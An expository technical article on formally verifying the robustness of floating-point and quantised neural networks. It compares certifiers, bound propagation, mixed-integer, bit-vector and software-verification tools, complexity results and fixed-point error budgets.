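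To show that such differences matter, Cordeiro and colleagues cite a 2.9% difference in accuracy when researchers repeated the same training run on different platforms, and a 6% difference for a whole image-recognition pipeline. Both figures include much more than the arithmetic of a fixed network, because small differences can grow over a long training run and the pipeline includes camera noise. The figures are good evidence that platforms disagree, but they don't measure how often a robustness certificate fails.

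Cordeiro and colleagues would like a single language for writing the network, its training and its specification, including the properties of its floating-point numbers. None of the tools they surveyed comes close to covering all of this. A more direct approach is to treat the network's low-level code as an ordinary program and check it with a software verifier, which can model floating-point operations exactly.

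*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested eight software verifiers on 912 neural-network verification problems. Without a model of the mathematical library, ESBMC solved 162 problems with no mistakes but ran out of time or memory on the other 750. CBMC solved 371 but reported 121 violations that did not exist. When CBMC was given a model of one widely used library, its false alarms fell to 25 and its correct answers fell to 354. PeSCo declared 10 faulty programs safe, which is a more dangerous mistake than a false alarm.

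## Proving robustness for the floating-point network

A robustness proof for a floating-point network has to show that the program returns the same class for every representable input within the stated distance. Researchers have tried four approaches:

- Prove robustness over the reals with some margin to spare, then show that rounding cannot use up the spare margin. This is fast, and one error bound can cover many implementations.
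- Propagate bounds that contain the program's rounded results. This needs no separate error analysis and can handle fairly large networks.
- Add rounding errors as extra variables in a mixed-integer program. The solver keeps track of how values depend on each other, so its bounds are tighter than intervals.
- Check the network's C code with a software verifier. This models each operation exactly, so a counterexample is a real failure of the program.

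### The margin test over the reals

Murray's certifier takes the first approach and builds on a test for real-arithmetic networks. A function has Lipschitz constant L if moving the input by a distance d never changes the output by more than L × d. For pictures, the distance is Euclidean, meaning the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Suppose a picture's dog score exceeds its cat score by m, and this margin has Lipschitz constant L. Within a distance ε of the picture, the margin is at least m − Lε, so the dog score stays higher if m > Lε. The certifier repeats the test for every other class.

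The constant L comes from the weights. Each layer can stretch the difference between two inputs by at most a factor of ‖W‖, the spectral norm of its weight matrix, and ReLU never stretches it. A valid L is therefore the product of the hidden layers' norms and the length of the difference between the dog and cat rows of the last matrix. The program computes the norms once per network, so each picture needs only one run of the network and a little arithmetic.

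An L that is too small would produce false certificates. Power iteration, a common way to compute a spectral norm, can give such an L because it approaches the true value from below. Murray uses Gram iteration, which approaches it from above. It starts from the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which is never smaller than the spectral norm but can be much larger. Multiplying a matrix by its own transpose squares the spectral norm, so after k such steps, the 2^k-th root of the resulting matrix's Frobenius norm is also an upper bound. For the 100 × 100 identity matrix, whose spectral norm is 1, the bound falls from 10 to 3.16 after one step, 1.78 after two and 1.0006 after twelve. The certifier does these multiplications in float64 and adds a bound on their rounding error. This took 19.5 seconds for a CIFAR-10 network, compared with tens of hours in exact rational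 arithmetic.

### Extending the test to floating point

The margin test does not carry over directly because a floating-point network has no useful Lipschitz constant. For example, the function (x + 2^24) − 2^24 equals x over the reals, so its constant is 1. In float32, x = 1 gives 0, because the sum is a tie and rounds down. The next representable input, 1 + 2^−23, gives 2, because the sum is just above the tie and rounds up. The output jumps by 2 when the input moves by 2^−23, so a Lipschitz constant would have to be at least 2^24, and almost no picture would pass the test.

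Murray therefore keeps the constant of the real-arithmetic network and bounds the rounding error separately, for all inputs within ε of x (the "ball" around x):

1. *Bound the activations.* Inputs in the ball have length at most r₀ = ‖x‖ + ε. A layer with bias b then gives activations of length at most r₁ = ‖W‖r₀ + ‖b‖, and so on through the network.
2. *Rule out overflow.* In each layer, every product must stay below the format's largest finite value, and so must the sum of the absolute products plus the bias, with an allowance for rounding.
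3. *Bound the deviation.* As in the earlier two-layer bound, each layer amplifies the incoming deviation and adds its own rounding error. This gives a bound Dₗ for each layer, starting from D₀ = 0.
4. *Apply the final test.* Let m be the margin that the floating-point program computes at x. The certifier issues a certificate if, for every other class, m − Lε − E_x − E_ball > 0.

E_x bounds the rounding error in the margin at x, and E_ball bounds it at every input in the ball. The test needs both because L applies only to the real-arithmetic network. Subtracting E_x from the computed margin at x gives a lower bound on the exact margin there. Then subtracting Lε gives a lower bound on the exact margin at any other input in the ball, and subtracting E_ball from that gives a lower bound on the computed margin at the same input.

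### A worked certificate

The numbers in this example are invented. A network has one hidden layer and no biases. The input has length 10 and ε is 0.1. The hidden layer's matrix has spectral norm 2, or 5 with every entry replaced by its absolute value. The dog and cat rows of the output layer differ by a vector of length 1.5, and the sum of the two rows' absolute values is a vector of length 4. The rounding coefficient κ is 0.0001, which is about right for sums of 1,700 terms in float32. The calculation leaves out the tiny terms for subnormal results.

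| Quantity | At x | Over the ball |
|---|---|---|
| Input length, r₀ | 10 | 10.1 |
| Hidden-layer deviation, D₁ = κ × 5 × r₀ | 0.005 | 0.00505 |
| Hidden-layer length, r₁ = 2 × r₀ | 20 | 20.2 |
| Margin error, (1.5 + 4κ) × D₁ + κ × 4 × r₁ | 0.0155 | 0.0157 |

All the values are far too small to overflow. The Lipschitz constant is 1.5 × 2 = 3, so Lε is 0.3, and the two margin errors together add about 0.031. A computed margin of 0.5 passes with about 0.169 to spare. A margin of 0.32 would pass the real-arithmetic test but fail this one. In float16, κ would be about 1.3 for sums of the same length, so D₁ would be about 65 and no realistic margin would pass.

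### Do real-arithmetic certificates fail in practice?

The Lipschitz test is conservative, so its safety margin might be large enough to cover the rounding error without any correction. Murray checked this on a formally verified certifier by Tobler, Syeda and Murray, which calculates exactly but assumes that the network's arithmetic is exact too. The networks classify MNIST digits, Fashion MNIST clothing and CIFAR-10 photographs, with standard distances of 0.3, 0.25 and 0.141 respectively.

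With no restriction on the inputs or the distance, false certificates were easy to find. The search stopped after finding 30 per network, all at distances between about 4 × 10^−8 and 2 × 10^−6. In float16, the distances ranged from about 4 × 10^−4 to 9 × 10^−3. At the standard distances, a search starting from the certified test images found no ordinary 8-bit image that refuted a certificate. This does not prove that no such image exists, but rounding errors in these networks are tiny and most images pass the test by a wide margin.

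The result changed when Murray altered the weights to add a large constant to every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtract its effect in the output layer. Over the reals, the two changes almost cancel, and L stays the same because it does not depend on biases. In float32, however, numbers near a million are 1/16 apart, so the output layer's sums have rounding errors proportional to these large values. Those errors remain after the final subtraction.

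| Dataset | Added constant | Certificates refuted at the standard distance | Share of certified images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 million | 24 | 0.25% |
| Fashion MNIST | 3 million | 204 | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 million | 370 | 7.9% |

These counts are minimums, since the search can miss counterexamples. The altered MNIST network still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, compared with 98.40% before, so an accuracy test would not have exposed the change.

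The floating-point certifier rejected every false certificate from both searches. It is sound on networks like the altered ones but not useful, because at the standard distances it certified no images on them, not even the thousands for which the search found no counterexample.

### What floating-point soundness costs

The extra terms in the test also make the certifier reject some inputs that pass the real-arithmetic version. The table shows verified accuracy, the percentage of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and the certifier certifies.

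| Dataset | Real arithmetic | float32, worst-case bounds | float32, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40 | 95.17 | 95.31 |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54 | 78.47 | 79.08 |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95 | 16.96 | 27.52 |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 62.69 | 59.13 | 61.97 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 75.37 | 74.54 | 75.01 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 71.25 | 68.33 | 70.06 |

For the last column, the certifier replaces some worst-case bounds with measurements from a float64 run of the network. To cover the ball, it measures the length of each layer's activations at x, then adds the float64 run's error bound and the most that a move of ε could change the length. This method requires a second run for every input, so Murray recommends it for checks before deployment.

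CIFAR-10 loses the most because rounding error grows with the length of the input, while the real-arithmetic test requires a margin in proportion to ε. Murray gives the ratio of r₀ to ε as 207 for CIFAR-10 and 35 for the 62-class EMNIST task. Network size does not explain the difference, since the 62-class EMNIST network has the same hidden layers and loses less than one percentage point. Width has a smaller effect. When the hidden layers of the HIGGS network grew from 128 to 1,024 neurons, the loss to rounding rose from 0.42 to 5.93 percentage points, and measurement recovered about four fifths of that loss.

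The method is fast. On a laptop processor, the basic test averaged 2 to 8 milliseconds per input, and the version with measurements averaged 5 to 16. Computing the norms took between 5.5 seconds and just over three minutes per network.

The guarantee assumes dense layers, in which every neuron takes input from every neuron in the previous layer, although Murray expects the theory to extend to convolutions. The activation function must introduce no rounding error, which allows ReLU but not sigmoid or tanh. The arithmetic must follow IEEE 754 with round-to-nearest and subnormal numbers. TensorFlow replaces float32 subnormals with zero, which the machine-checked proof does not yet cover, so the experiments ran in NumPy instead. The certifier program itself is unverified.

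### Bound propagation and ERAN

ERAN, a verifier from ETH Zürich, propagates bounds that allow for the network's rounding. Its GPUPoly component gives each neuron a linear upper and lower bound in terms of the previous layer, then substitutes these bounds backwards until they depend only on the input. All the coefficients are intervals with endpoints rounded outwards. To cover rounding in the network, GPUPoly also moves each product outwards by one representable number. It makes no separate allowance for the network's additions, because the analysis already rounds its own additions outwards at the same precision. An analysis in float32 or float64 therefore certifies a network that runs at the same precision.

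The GPUPoly paper claims that these certificates hold for any order of addition, and Murray assumes that they do. The claim may not hold for long sums. Adding 2^24 and 4,096 ones in float32 returns 2^24 if the large number comes first, but 2^24 + 4,096 if the ones come first. An analysis that adds the ones first could miss the smaller result, because moving each product by one representable number shifts the bounds by only a few units.

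Murray compared the two tools on five image networks, using both the standard float32 version of GPUPoly and a modified version. The modified version runs the analysis in float64 but widens each product by float32's rounding error. It undercounts the rounding in additions, so it is not sound for float32, and its results are more favourable to ERAN than a sound version's would be. The table again shows verified accuracy in percent.

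| Dataset | Murray's certifier, float32 with measurements | GPUPoly, real arithmetic | GPUPoly, modified | GPUPoly, standard float32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.31 | 97.09 | 96.73 | 90.46 |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.08 | 49.43 | 17.49 | 0.02 |
| CIFAR-10 | 27.52 | 41.26 | 3.00 | 0.02 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 75.01 | 74.46 | 52.13 | 0.00 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 70.06 | 54.54 | 0.69 | 0.00 |

GPUPoly loses so much because it widens every product and the widening compounds as it substitutes backwards, whereas Murray's method adds one error term per layer. GPUPoly was also slower. Its modified version took 92 to 547 milliseconds per image on a data-centre graphics processor.

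The comparison is somewhat uneven. ERAN had an easier task because it limits the change to each pixel instead of the total distance, so it had to cover a smaller set of images. On the other hand, the networks had been trained to keep their Lipschitz constants small, which suits a Lipschitz certifier. Neither tool lost any certificates to rounding in float64, so running the network in float64 is another option when the extra computation is acceptable.

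### Mixed-integer and constraint solvers

A mixed-integer program can account for rounding by adding a variable for each operation that rounds. For the network max(0, 2x + 1), the constraint v = 2x + 1 becomes v = 2x + 1 + δ. If x lies between −1 and 1, doubling is exact in float32 and the addition rounds by at most 2^−23, so the program also includes the constraint −2^−23 ≤ δ ≤ 2^−23.

This encoding is sound because it allows every value that the network can return, but it also allows some values that the network cannot return. When the solver checks whether the output can exceed 3, it finds x = 1 and δ = 2^−23, although the float32 program returns exactly 3 at x = 1. Unlike plain intervals, the encoding records which terms share an input. For max(0, 2x + 1) − 2·max(0, x) on [0, 1], where plain intervals gave [−1, 3], the solver would show that the output is within a millionth of 1.

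FMIPVerify, by Yang and colleagues, uses mixed-integer programming to verify floating-point networks. According to Murray, its developers tested it on images reduced to 7 × 7 pixels, with networks about a tenth the size of those Murray tested. The solver must also handle its own rounding correctly. Tsao and Talbot warn that verifiers with carefully rounded bounds can lose soundness when they pass difficult cases to a mixed-integer solver. They also point out that the verifier PyRAT rounds its bounds outwards on ordinary processors but not on graphics processors, where it relies on PyTorch, which cannot control the rounding direction.

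Tsao and Talbot propose a constraint solver called JET, which keeps an outward-rounded interval for every variable and narrows these intervals in both directions. For example, to check whether max(0, 2x + 1) can exceed 2.5 for x in [−1, 1], JET works backwards from the output and finds that x would have to be above 0.75. It then splits the remaining range and repeats, treating boxes narrower than 10^−6 as undecided. JET models ReLU directly as a maximum, so it needs no 0-or-1 variables. In preliminary tests on logic formulas encoded as ReLU networks, its results were consistently sound, while several leading verifiers made mistakes. But JET's constraints describe the real-arithmetic network, so its intervals account for the verifier's rounding errors and not the network's. To cover the floating-point program as well, JET would need error variables like δ.

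### Checking the C code

A software verifier works from the code, so it can find failures that exist only in floating point. Over the reals, the activation function SoftSign, x/(|x| + 1), never decreases as x increases. But *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* shows that in float32 an input of 15 gives 0.9375, while 15.00000286 gives about 0.93749994. To find such a pair, the verifier lets both inputs take any float32 value, assumes that the first is at least as large as the second, and searches for a run of the program in which the first gives the smaller output.

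That study's benchmark, NeuroCodeBench 2.0, has 912 C programs, from single functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. The property holds in 450 of them and fails in 462. For functions of one variable, the researchers established the right answer by testing every float32 input. For other programs, they designed the network so that the answer was known, or used counterexamples from VNN-COMP after checking that these also worked in the C code. Each tool had 15 minutes of processor time and 15 GB of memory per problem.

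| Tool | Right | Wrong | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 10 | 853 |
| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 | 875 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 | 864 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 898 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 903 |

The answer key may contain mistakes. Some of its "safe" verdicts come from VNN-COMP tools that assume real arithmetic. The "safe" verdicts for one family of networks rely on a Lipschitz constant proved over the reals, and that proof does not cover the float32 program. Rounding error would rarely be large enough to matter, but these verdicts are less certain than the ones from exhaustive testing.

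The tools did best on individual functions and layers. On the networks taken from VNN-COMP, only CBMC gave any correct answers, all on reinforcement-learning problems, where it solved 80 of 296. Those networks have two hidden layers of 64 to 256 neurons. No tool solved any of the 35 probability-density problems.

Proving that a property holds is much harder than finding a counterexample. In the Lipschitz family, ESBMC proved properties only for networks with layers of four neurons, and every problem it solved on a wider network had a counterexample. In another family, it solved all the problems based on five-variable logic formulas, which use networks with at most 322 parameters, and four problems based on eight-variable formulas.

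Progress has been uneven. An earlier version of the benchmark exposed a serious error in ESBMC. The developers fixed it, and ESBMC's wrong answers fell from 295 to none in 2024. The 2025 version of ESBMC gave 231 right answers and 10 wrong ones, and the 2026 version gave 114 right answers and no wrong ones.

### What floating-point networks can represent

*Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* proves that neither rounding nor the need for a simple proof limits, in principle, how good a certifiable network can be. For any classifier on floating-point inputs between −1 and 1 that is robust on a given set of inputs, there is a floating-point network that gives the same answers on that set, and interval analysis alone can prove it robust there. The low verified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is therefore not evidence of such a limit.

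This result follows from a stronger theorem about any real-valued function whose outputs are rounded to the format. Some floating-point network matches the rounded function exactly, and interval analysis of that network returns exactly the smallest and largest outputs for every box of inputs. Loose intervals therefore come from how a particular network computes a function, and another network can compute the same function without them. For example, max(0, 2x + 1) − 2·max(0, x) gives loose intervals on [0, 1], but max(0, 0·x + 1) has the same value there and gives the exact interval [1, 1].

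Networks over the reals can come arbitrarily close to this ideal but cannot reach it even for some simple functions, because a box contains infinitely many points. A floating-point box contains finitely many points, so a large enough network can fit them all. The existing proof for real-number networks does not work unchanged in floating point, because one of its building blocks computes the smaller of two numbers from ReLUs of x + y and x − y. In float32, with x = 1 and y = 2^−25, both x + y and x − y round to 1, and the block returns 0 instead of y.

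Rounding can also expand what a network can compute. In real arithmetic, a network without an activation function can compute only a linear function plus a constant. The floating-point theorem holds even without an activation function, because rounding is non-linear. For example, rounding makes (x + 2^24) − 2^24 jump from 0 to 2 as x increases.

The theorem covers ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and several other activation functions, provided the program rounds them correctly and adds in a fixed order. It does not help find a robust classifier, and it does not show that training would find a network of this kind or that the network would be small enough to use.

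### Comparing the methods

The table summarises the tools that check a given network. The weight counts follow from the layer sizes that Murray reports.

| Method | Arithmetic covered | Largest network | Remaining assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-arithmetic proof plus deviation bound (Murray) | IEEE float32, rounded to nearest | Five hidden layers of 1,024 neurons, about 4.2 million weights | Dense layers, activations that do not round, and a correct certifier program |
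| Bound propagation (ERAN's GPUPoly) | float64 or float32, matching the analysis | Eight hidden layers of 512 neurons, about 2.3 million weights, in Murray's tests; almost no certificates in float32 | The bounds cover the order of addition that the program uses |
| Mixed-integer programming (FMIPVerify) | Floating point | Networks for 7 × 7 images | The solver handles its own rounding correctly |
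| Constraint solving (JET, by Tsao and Talbot) | Real arithmetic, with the verifier's own rounding covered | Logic formulas encoded as ReLU networks | Rounding in the network does not change the result |
| Software verification (CBMC) | float32 operations in the C code | Two hidden layers of up to 256 neurons, with 80 of 296 problems solved | The tool is correct, and the compiled program keeps the arithmetic of the C code |

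## Verifying integer and quantised networks

Software verifiers that model every floating-point operation can handle only small networks. Quantised networks remove one source of this difficulty, rounding in long sums, because integer addition is exact unless it overflows. A proof then has to rule out overflow and account for a few roundings per neuron instead of thousands.

### One weight and one activation

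*Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) models the quantisation scheme that PyTorch and TensorFlow use. The scheme stores a real number r as the integer q = round(r/s + z), which represents the value s(q − z). The scale s is the spacing between representable values, and the zero point z is the integer that represents 0.

Suppose a neuron with no bias receives an activation of 1.3, stored with scale 1/64 and zero point 64. Its weight is 0.7, stored with scale 1/128 and zero point 0.

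1. *Quantise.* The activation becomes 147, because 1.3 × 64 + 64 = 147.2. The weight becomes 90, because 0.7 × 128 = 89.6.
2. *Multiply.* Subtracting the zero point from 147 leaves 83, and 90 × 83 = 7,470. This integer represents 7,470/8,192, or about 0.912.
3. *Accumulate.* The program adds the products from the neuron's other inputs, if it has any.
4. *Rescale.* If the output has scale 1/32 and zero point 0, the program multiplies the total by (1/128 × 1/64)/(1/32) = 1/256. This gives 29.18, which rounds to 29 and represents about 0.906.
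5. *Clip.* A result outside the output's range, such as 0 to 255, becomes the nearest endpoint.

The true product is 0.91. Multiplication and accumulation are exact if the results fit in the integer type, so all the error comes from quantising, rescaling and clipping. The rescaling factor here is a power of two. If it were not, the program might have to store an approximation, and the specification would have to state which one.

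The specification also has to state the rounding rule. Huang and colleagues' constraints round 2.5 up to 3, whereas round-to-nearest-even gives 2. *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner, 2020) describes rescaling as rounding towards zero but implements it as an arithmetic shift, which rounds down. The two rules can give different results for negative totals. Rounding −7/2 towards zero gives −3, while rounding it down gives −4. If the program then adds a bias of 5, the neuron outputs 2 in the first case and 1 in the second.

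### How wide the accumulator must be

Signed 8-bit integers run from −128 to 127, so the largest possible product of two is (−128) × (−128) = 2^14. A signed 32-bit accumulator holds values up to 2^31 − 1. It can add up to 131,071 such products in any order without overflowing, because 131,071 × 2^14 is just below 2^31, but one more product could make it overflow. A bias added in the same register must also fit, and in the worst case 131,071 products leave room for a bias of at most 16,383.

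The limit depends on the integer types. According to Huang and colleagues, PyTorch usually stores weights as signed integers and activations as unsigned ones. An 8-bit activation can then differ from its zero point by up to 255, so a product can have a magnitude of up to 32,640, and the safe length falls to 65,793 terms. The sum of just two products of signed 8-bit numbers can overflow a 16-bit accumulator.

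Giacobbe and colleagues give a general rule that a sum of k products of B-bit numbers needs 2B + log₂ k bits. For 4,096 products of 8-bit numbers, that is 28 bits. The rule allows for the worst possible weights, but a verifier can use the actual ones to prove a tighter bound. If the 4,096 weights have an average absolute value of 10, the total cannot exceed 4,096 × 10 × 128, or about 5.2 million, which fits in 24 bits.

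Once the verifier has ruled out overflow, it can ignore the reduction order, which is what defeats interval bounds in floating point.

### Wraparound and saturation

If a sum can overflow, the result depends on what the machine does with a value that does not fit. Under wraparound, it discards the high bits, so in signed 8-bit arithmetic 127 + 1 gives −128. Under saturation, it returns the nearest representable value.

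| Policy | (100 + 100) − 100 | 100 + (100 − 100) | 100 + 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wraparound | 100 | 100 | −56 |
| Saturation | 27 | 100 | 127 |

Wraparound addition is associative because it is ordinary addition modulo 256. Partial sums can overflow without changing the result, as long as the final total fits. In the first column, 200 wraps to −56, and subtracting 100 gives −156, which wraps to 100, the correct answer. If the true total does not fit, every order of addition gives the same wrong number.

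Saturating addition is not associative. Once a partial sum exceeds the limit, the excess is discarded, so a verifier must either prove that every partial sum stays within range or model the additions in the program's exact order. Clipping a layer's total after the summation does not cause this problem.

Neither policy signals an overflow, so if a dog score of 200 wraps to −56, the classifier simply picks another animal.

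### Bit-vector solvers

A bit-vector solver is an SMT solver whose variables are fixed-width integers and whose operations match the machine's, including shifts and wraparound. The verifier writes one formula for each neuron, covering its sum, shift, bias and clipping. The solver reduces these formulas, together with the negated property, to logic on individual bits, so any solution gives an input on which the specified network violates the property.

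Giacobbe and colleagues built the first complete verifier of this kind for networks with more than one bit per number. Their main network, an MNIST digit classifier, had 890 neurons, including its 784 inputs. When the formula added products from left to right, the solver Boolector took a median of 3 hours 25 minutes per picture at 6 bits and reached its 16-hour time limit at higher precisions. When the formula repeatedly split each sum in half, the median fell to 18 minutes at 6 bits and was just under 9 hours at 10 bits. This rearrangement is valid only because integer addition is associative.

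They used the tool to show that robustness need not improve with more bits. For example, 0.32 becomes 0.5, 0.25 and 0.375 when rounded to one, two and three binary places. If a decision depends on whether the value exceeds 0.3, rounding to one or three places gives the right answer, but rounding to two gives the wrong one.

The effect also appeared in the trained network. Some pictures were robust at 7 bits but had adversarial examples at 9 and 10. On 244 pictures that every method could decide, a proof about the real-arithmetic network was often misleading:

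| Bits | Only the real-arithmetic network was robust | Only the quantised network was robust |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 25.0% | 3.3% |
| 8 | 2.9% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 0.4% | 0.4% |

Much of the 25% is probably due to lost accuracy, since the 6-bit network classified only 73.4% of these pictures correctly, compared with 94.7% for the original.

In *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020) made the method much faster on a 6-bit network with the same layer sizes and 52,650 parameters. They first run an interval analysis. If it shows that a neuron's total is always below zero, they can replace that neuron with 0 in the formula, so the solver has one fewer decision to make. They also give each variable only as many bits as its interval requires and reuse multiplications, for example by computing 6x as 3x shifted by one place.

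When each pixel could change by one brightness level, the new tool solved all 99 cases, while the earlier encoding, using the same logic solver, solved 92. With changes of up to four levels, the new tool solved 55.7% of cases and the earlier encoding solved 1.0%. The median time on solved cases fell from 2,798 seconds to 5 seconds.

Almost all of this gain came from the interval analysis and the simplifications it allowed. The share of solved cases fell from 81.3% to 22.5% without the simplified activation functions, but stayed above 80% without the narrower variables or the reused multiplications.

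### How hard the problem is in theory

Henzinger and colleagues also proved that verifying quantised networks is PSPACE-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving it takes a very long time. Verifying real-arithmetic networks against linear constraints is only NP-complete. In an NP problem, a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, even if finding one takes a very long time. Quantisation therefore seemed to make verification harder.

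*The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) shows that this reading is too broad. If the network is already quantised, verification is NP-complete, both for linear constraints and for properties stated in terms of individual bits. Running the network on a proposed counterexample is enough to check it.

The PSPACE result concerns a different problem, in which the solver receives the original weights and the bit width, written as a number. A width of 1,000,000 can be written in seven digits, but a value of that width has a million bits, so a counterexample can be exponentially longer than the problem statement. Alsmann and colleagues attribute the extra difficulty to the bit-level specification language, but their results show that the difficulty requires both this language and a width given as a number. With linear constraints,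 the problem stays NP-complete.

For an 8-bit network on a real chip, quantisation does not move the verification problem into a harder complexity class, but the problem can still be very hard. If each of the 784 pixels in an MNIST picture can stay the same, rise by one level or fall by one level, there are up to 3^784, or about 10^374, pictures to consider.

### Integer programming and interval methods

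Integer programming describes the network with linear constraints on whole-number variables. Rounding fits this form well. If v is the rescaled total, Huang and colleagues require an integer y with

y − v ≤ 0.5 and v − y ≤ 0.5 − ε.

For v = 29.18, only y = 29 satisfies both. The small constant ε prevents two solutions at a tie. In the earlier example, v is always a multiple of 1/256, so ε = 1/256 makes the encoding exact. Clipping requires a few extra binary variables. *QVIP* (2022) also uses integer programming, but Huang and colleagues say their own method was the first formal method to capture the quantisation scheme of the popular frameworks precisely.

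The solver may be inexact even though the encoding is exact. Zombori and colleagues' backdoor exploited rounding inside this type of solver. A solver that tolerates small constraint violations could also choose the wrong integer near a tie if ε is smaller than its tolerance.

Interval methods are simpler for integers than for floating point, because the endpoints of a sum need no outward rounding. Rounding and clipping never make a larger total produce a smaller result, so a verifier can bound the result by applying them to each endpoint. If a rescaled total lies in [−3.2, 29.18] and the output range is 0 to 255, the result lies in [0, 29]. The bounds can still be loose when several terms share an input.

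Huang and colleagues combine the methods in a tool called EQV. It first searches for a counterexample using gradients, which it computes as if the rounding function were a straight line. If the search fails, EQV tries to prove the property with bound propagation and passes only the unresolved cases to the integer-programming solver. They report that EQV handles networks more than twice as large as earlier tools could and is up to 100 times faster than integer programming alone.

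*ProCerDCL* (2026) statistically estimates the robustness of networks that have passed through a deep-learning compiler by running them on randomly drawn inputs. In two settings using real 8-bit engines in TensorRT, NVIDIA's software for running trained networks, it reached a conclusion for 100 and 99 of 100 cases. This provides evidence about the deployed network without requiring a model of its arithmetic. However, random sampling can miss a small set of failing inputs that a proof would have to cover.

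### Comparing the quantised network with its original

A proof about a quantised network does not by itself apply to the original network. Transferring a robustness proof requires a bound D on the difference between the two networks' scores and a margin of more than 2D, as with rounding error.

*Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (Debbas, Goubault and Putot, 2026) computes such bounds with zonotopes. A zonotope writes each value as a centre plus multiples of shared symbols that range from −1 to 1. If x lies in [0, 1], it becomes 0.5 + 0.5e, and x − x cancels to 0, whereas plain intervals give [−1, 1]. Rounding adds a new symbol for the rounding error, which is at most 1/2. Debbas and colleagues treat rounding and clipping as one operation, which halves the number of new symbols and tightens the bound. A slower version solves linear programs to use added constraints,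 such as that a clipped value is never negative.

They tested the method on ten ACAS Xu networks, which choose manoeuvres to avoid aircraft collisions. Each has six hidden layers of 50 neurons and about 13,000 weights. The table compares the constrained zonotopes with the symbolic mode of an earlier tool, QEBVerif. It gives the average width of the bound on the difference and the average time, over precisions of 6, 8 and 10 bits.

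| Largest change to each input | Zonotopes with constraints | QEBVerif |
|---|---|---|
| 3/256 | 1.4 in 0.09 s | 8.5 in 0.42 s |
| 6/256 | 4.7 in 0.17 s | 14.9 in 0.49 s |
| 26/256 | 705.6 in 0.69 s | 435.0 in 0.66 s |

Zonotopes without constraints took only 1 to 3 milliseconds, but their bounds were about 1.6 times as wide.

The wide bounds at larger distances probably come more from the analysis than from the quantisation. At 19/256, the zonotope bounds changed by less than 0.3% between 6 and 10 bits, although the extra bits should make the true difference much smaller. One reason is that the method analyses the two networks separately. If both networks returned their input, a number between 0 and 1, separate analyses would allow a difference of up to 1 because they ignore the fact that the input is the same. Debbas and colleagues tried sharing the input symbols, but the average width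 hardly changed, so most of the looseness must arise later in the network.

The networks in these 2026 experiments have fewer weights than the one Henzinger and colleagues verified in 2020, but the tasks differ, because the newer experiments bound the gap between two networks over a region, while the 2020 work decided whether one network was robust. Debbas and colleagues write that exact methods still scale poorly.

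### Fixed-point code with an error budget

A programmer can also start from the permitted error and choose number formats that meet it. Szász and colleagues cite fixed-point quantisation with a bounded rounding error (Lohar and colleagues, 2023) as a possible route to practically sound verification.

The bound is easy to derive because a fixed-point sum is exact. With F fractional bits, each neuron rounds only once, when it rescales its total, so the rounding error is at most h = 2^−(F+1) however many terms the sum contains. In floating point, the coefficient in the worst-case error bound grows with the number of terms.

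If two layers each have a weight matrix whose largest absolute row sum is 10, and the format can represent the weights and inputs exactly, the output error is at most 10h₁ + h₂, where h₁ and h₂ are the largest rounding errors in the first and second layers. The first layer's error is multiplied by 10 because the second layer can magnify it tenfold. Keeping the total error below 0.01 requires 10 fractional bits in both layers if they use the same format. But the second layer's error is not magnified, so 10 bits in the first layer and 7 in the second are also enough, with a total error of at most 0.0088. An interval analysis then determines how many bits each value needs before the binary point to avoid overflow. Choosing formats to meet a proved error bound is called fixed-point synthesis.

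Rounding can erase small updates inside a deep network, just as it can during low-precision training. Soltanalian (2026), in *When Can Depth Replace Precision?*, asks when extra layers can compensate for fewer bits. Suppose a network starts from 0 and adds 1/200 in each of 200 layers, storing the running value in steps of 1/64. The exact result is 1, but each update is less than half a step, so every layer rounds the value back to 0. Splitting the same total across more layers would make each update even smaller.

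The remedy is to store the part lost to rounding in a separate register and add it to the next update. At every layer, the stored value plus this remainder equals the exact running total. After 200 layers, that total is 1. The stored value is a multiple of 1/64 and lies within 1/128 of the total, so it is exactly 1. The remainder needs a finer unit than 1/64. A unit of 1/1,600 works, because 1/200 is 8 of these units and 1/64 is 25. A 6-bit signed register is large enough.

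Soltanalian's accompanying Lean proofs cover several exact results, including the disappearance of small updates, the conservation of the total and sufficient register widths. They do not cover the whole theory, which also concerns how closely deep low-precision networks can approximate a given function. They also do not show that a particular trained network meets the theorems' conditions, so each implementation needs its own overflow check.

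### Where integer arithmetic is worth its cost

The case for integers is strongest in small safety-critical devices. Integer arithmetic uses less memory and power than floating point, and its exact sums make it easier to prove properties of a network and to get the same results on different machines. Henzinger and colleagues give the example of Tesla's Autopilot Hardware 3.0, a car computer designed to run 8-bit quantised networks. Such networks can be far larger than those in the experiments above, so the theoretical advantage of integers has not yet led to a proof for a system of this kind.

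Quantised language models benefit less from integer proofs. Many use integers for the large matrix products but keep floating-point scale factors, normalisation and softmax, so an integer proof covers only the matrix products. Others store only the weights as integers and convert them back to floating point before multiplying, so an integer proof covers none of their matrix arithmetic. In both cases, the remaining operations need the floating-point methods described earlier.

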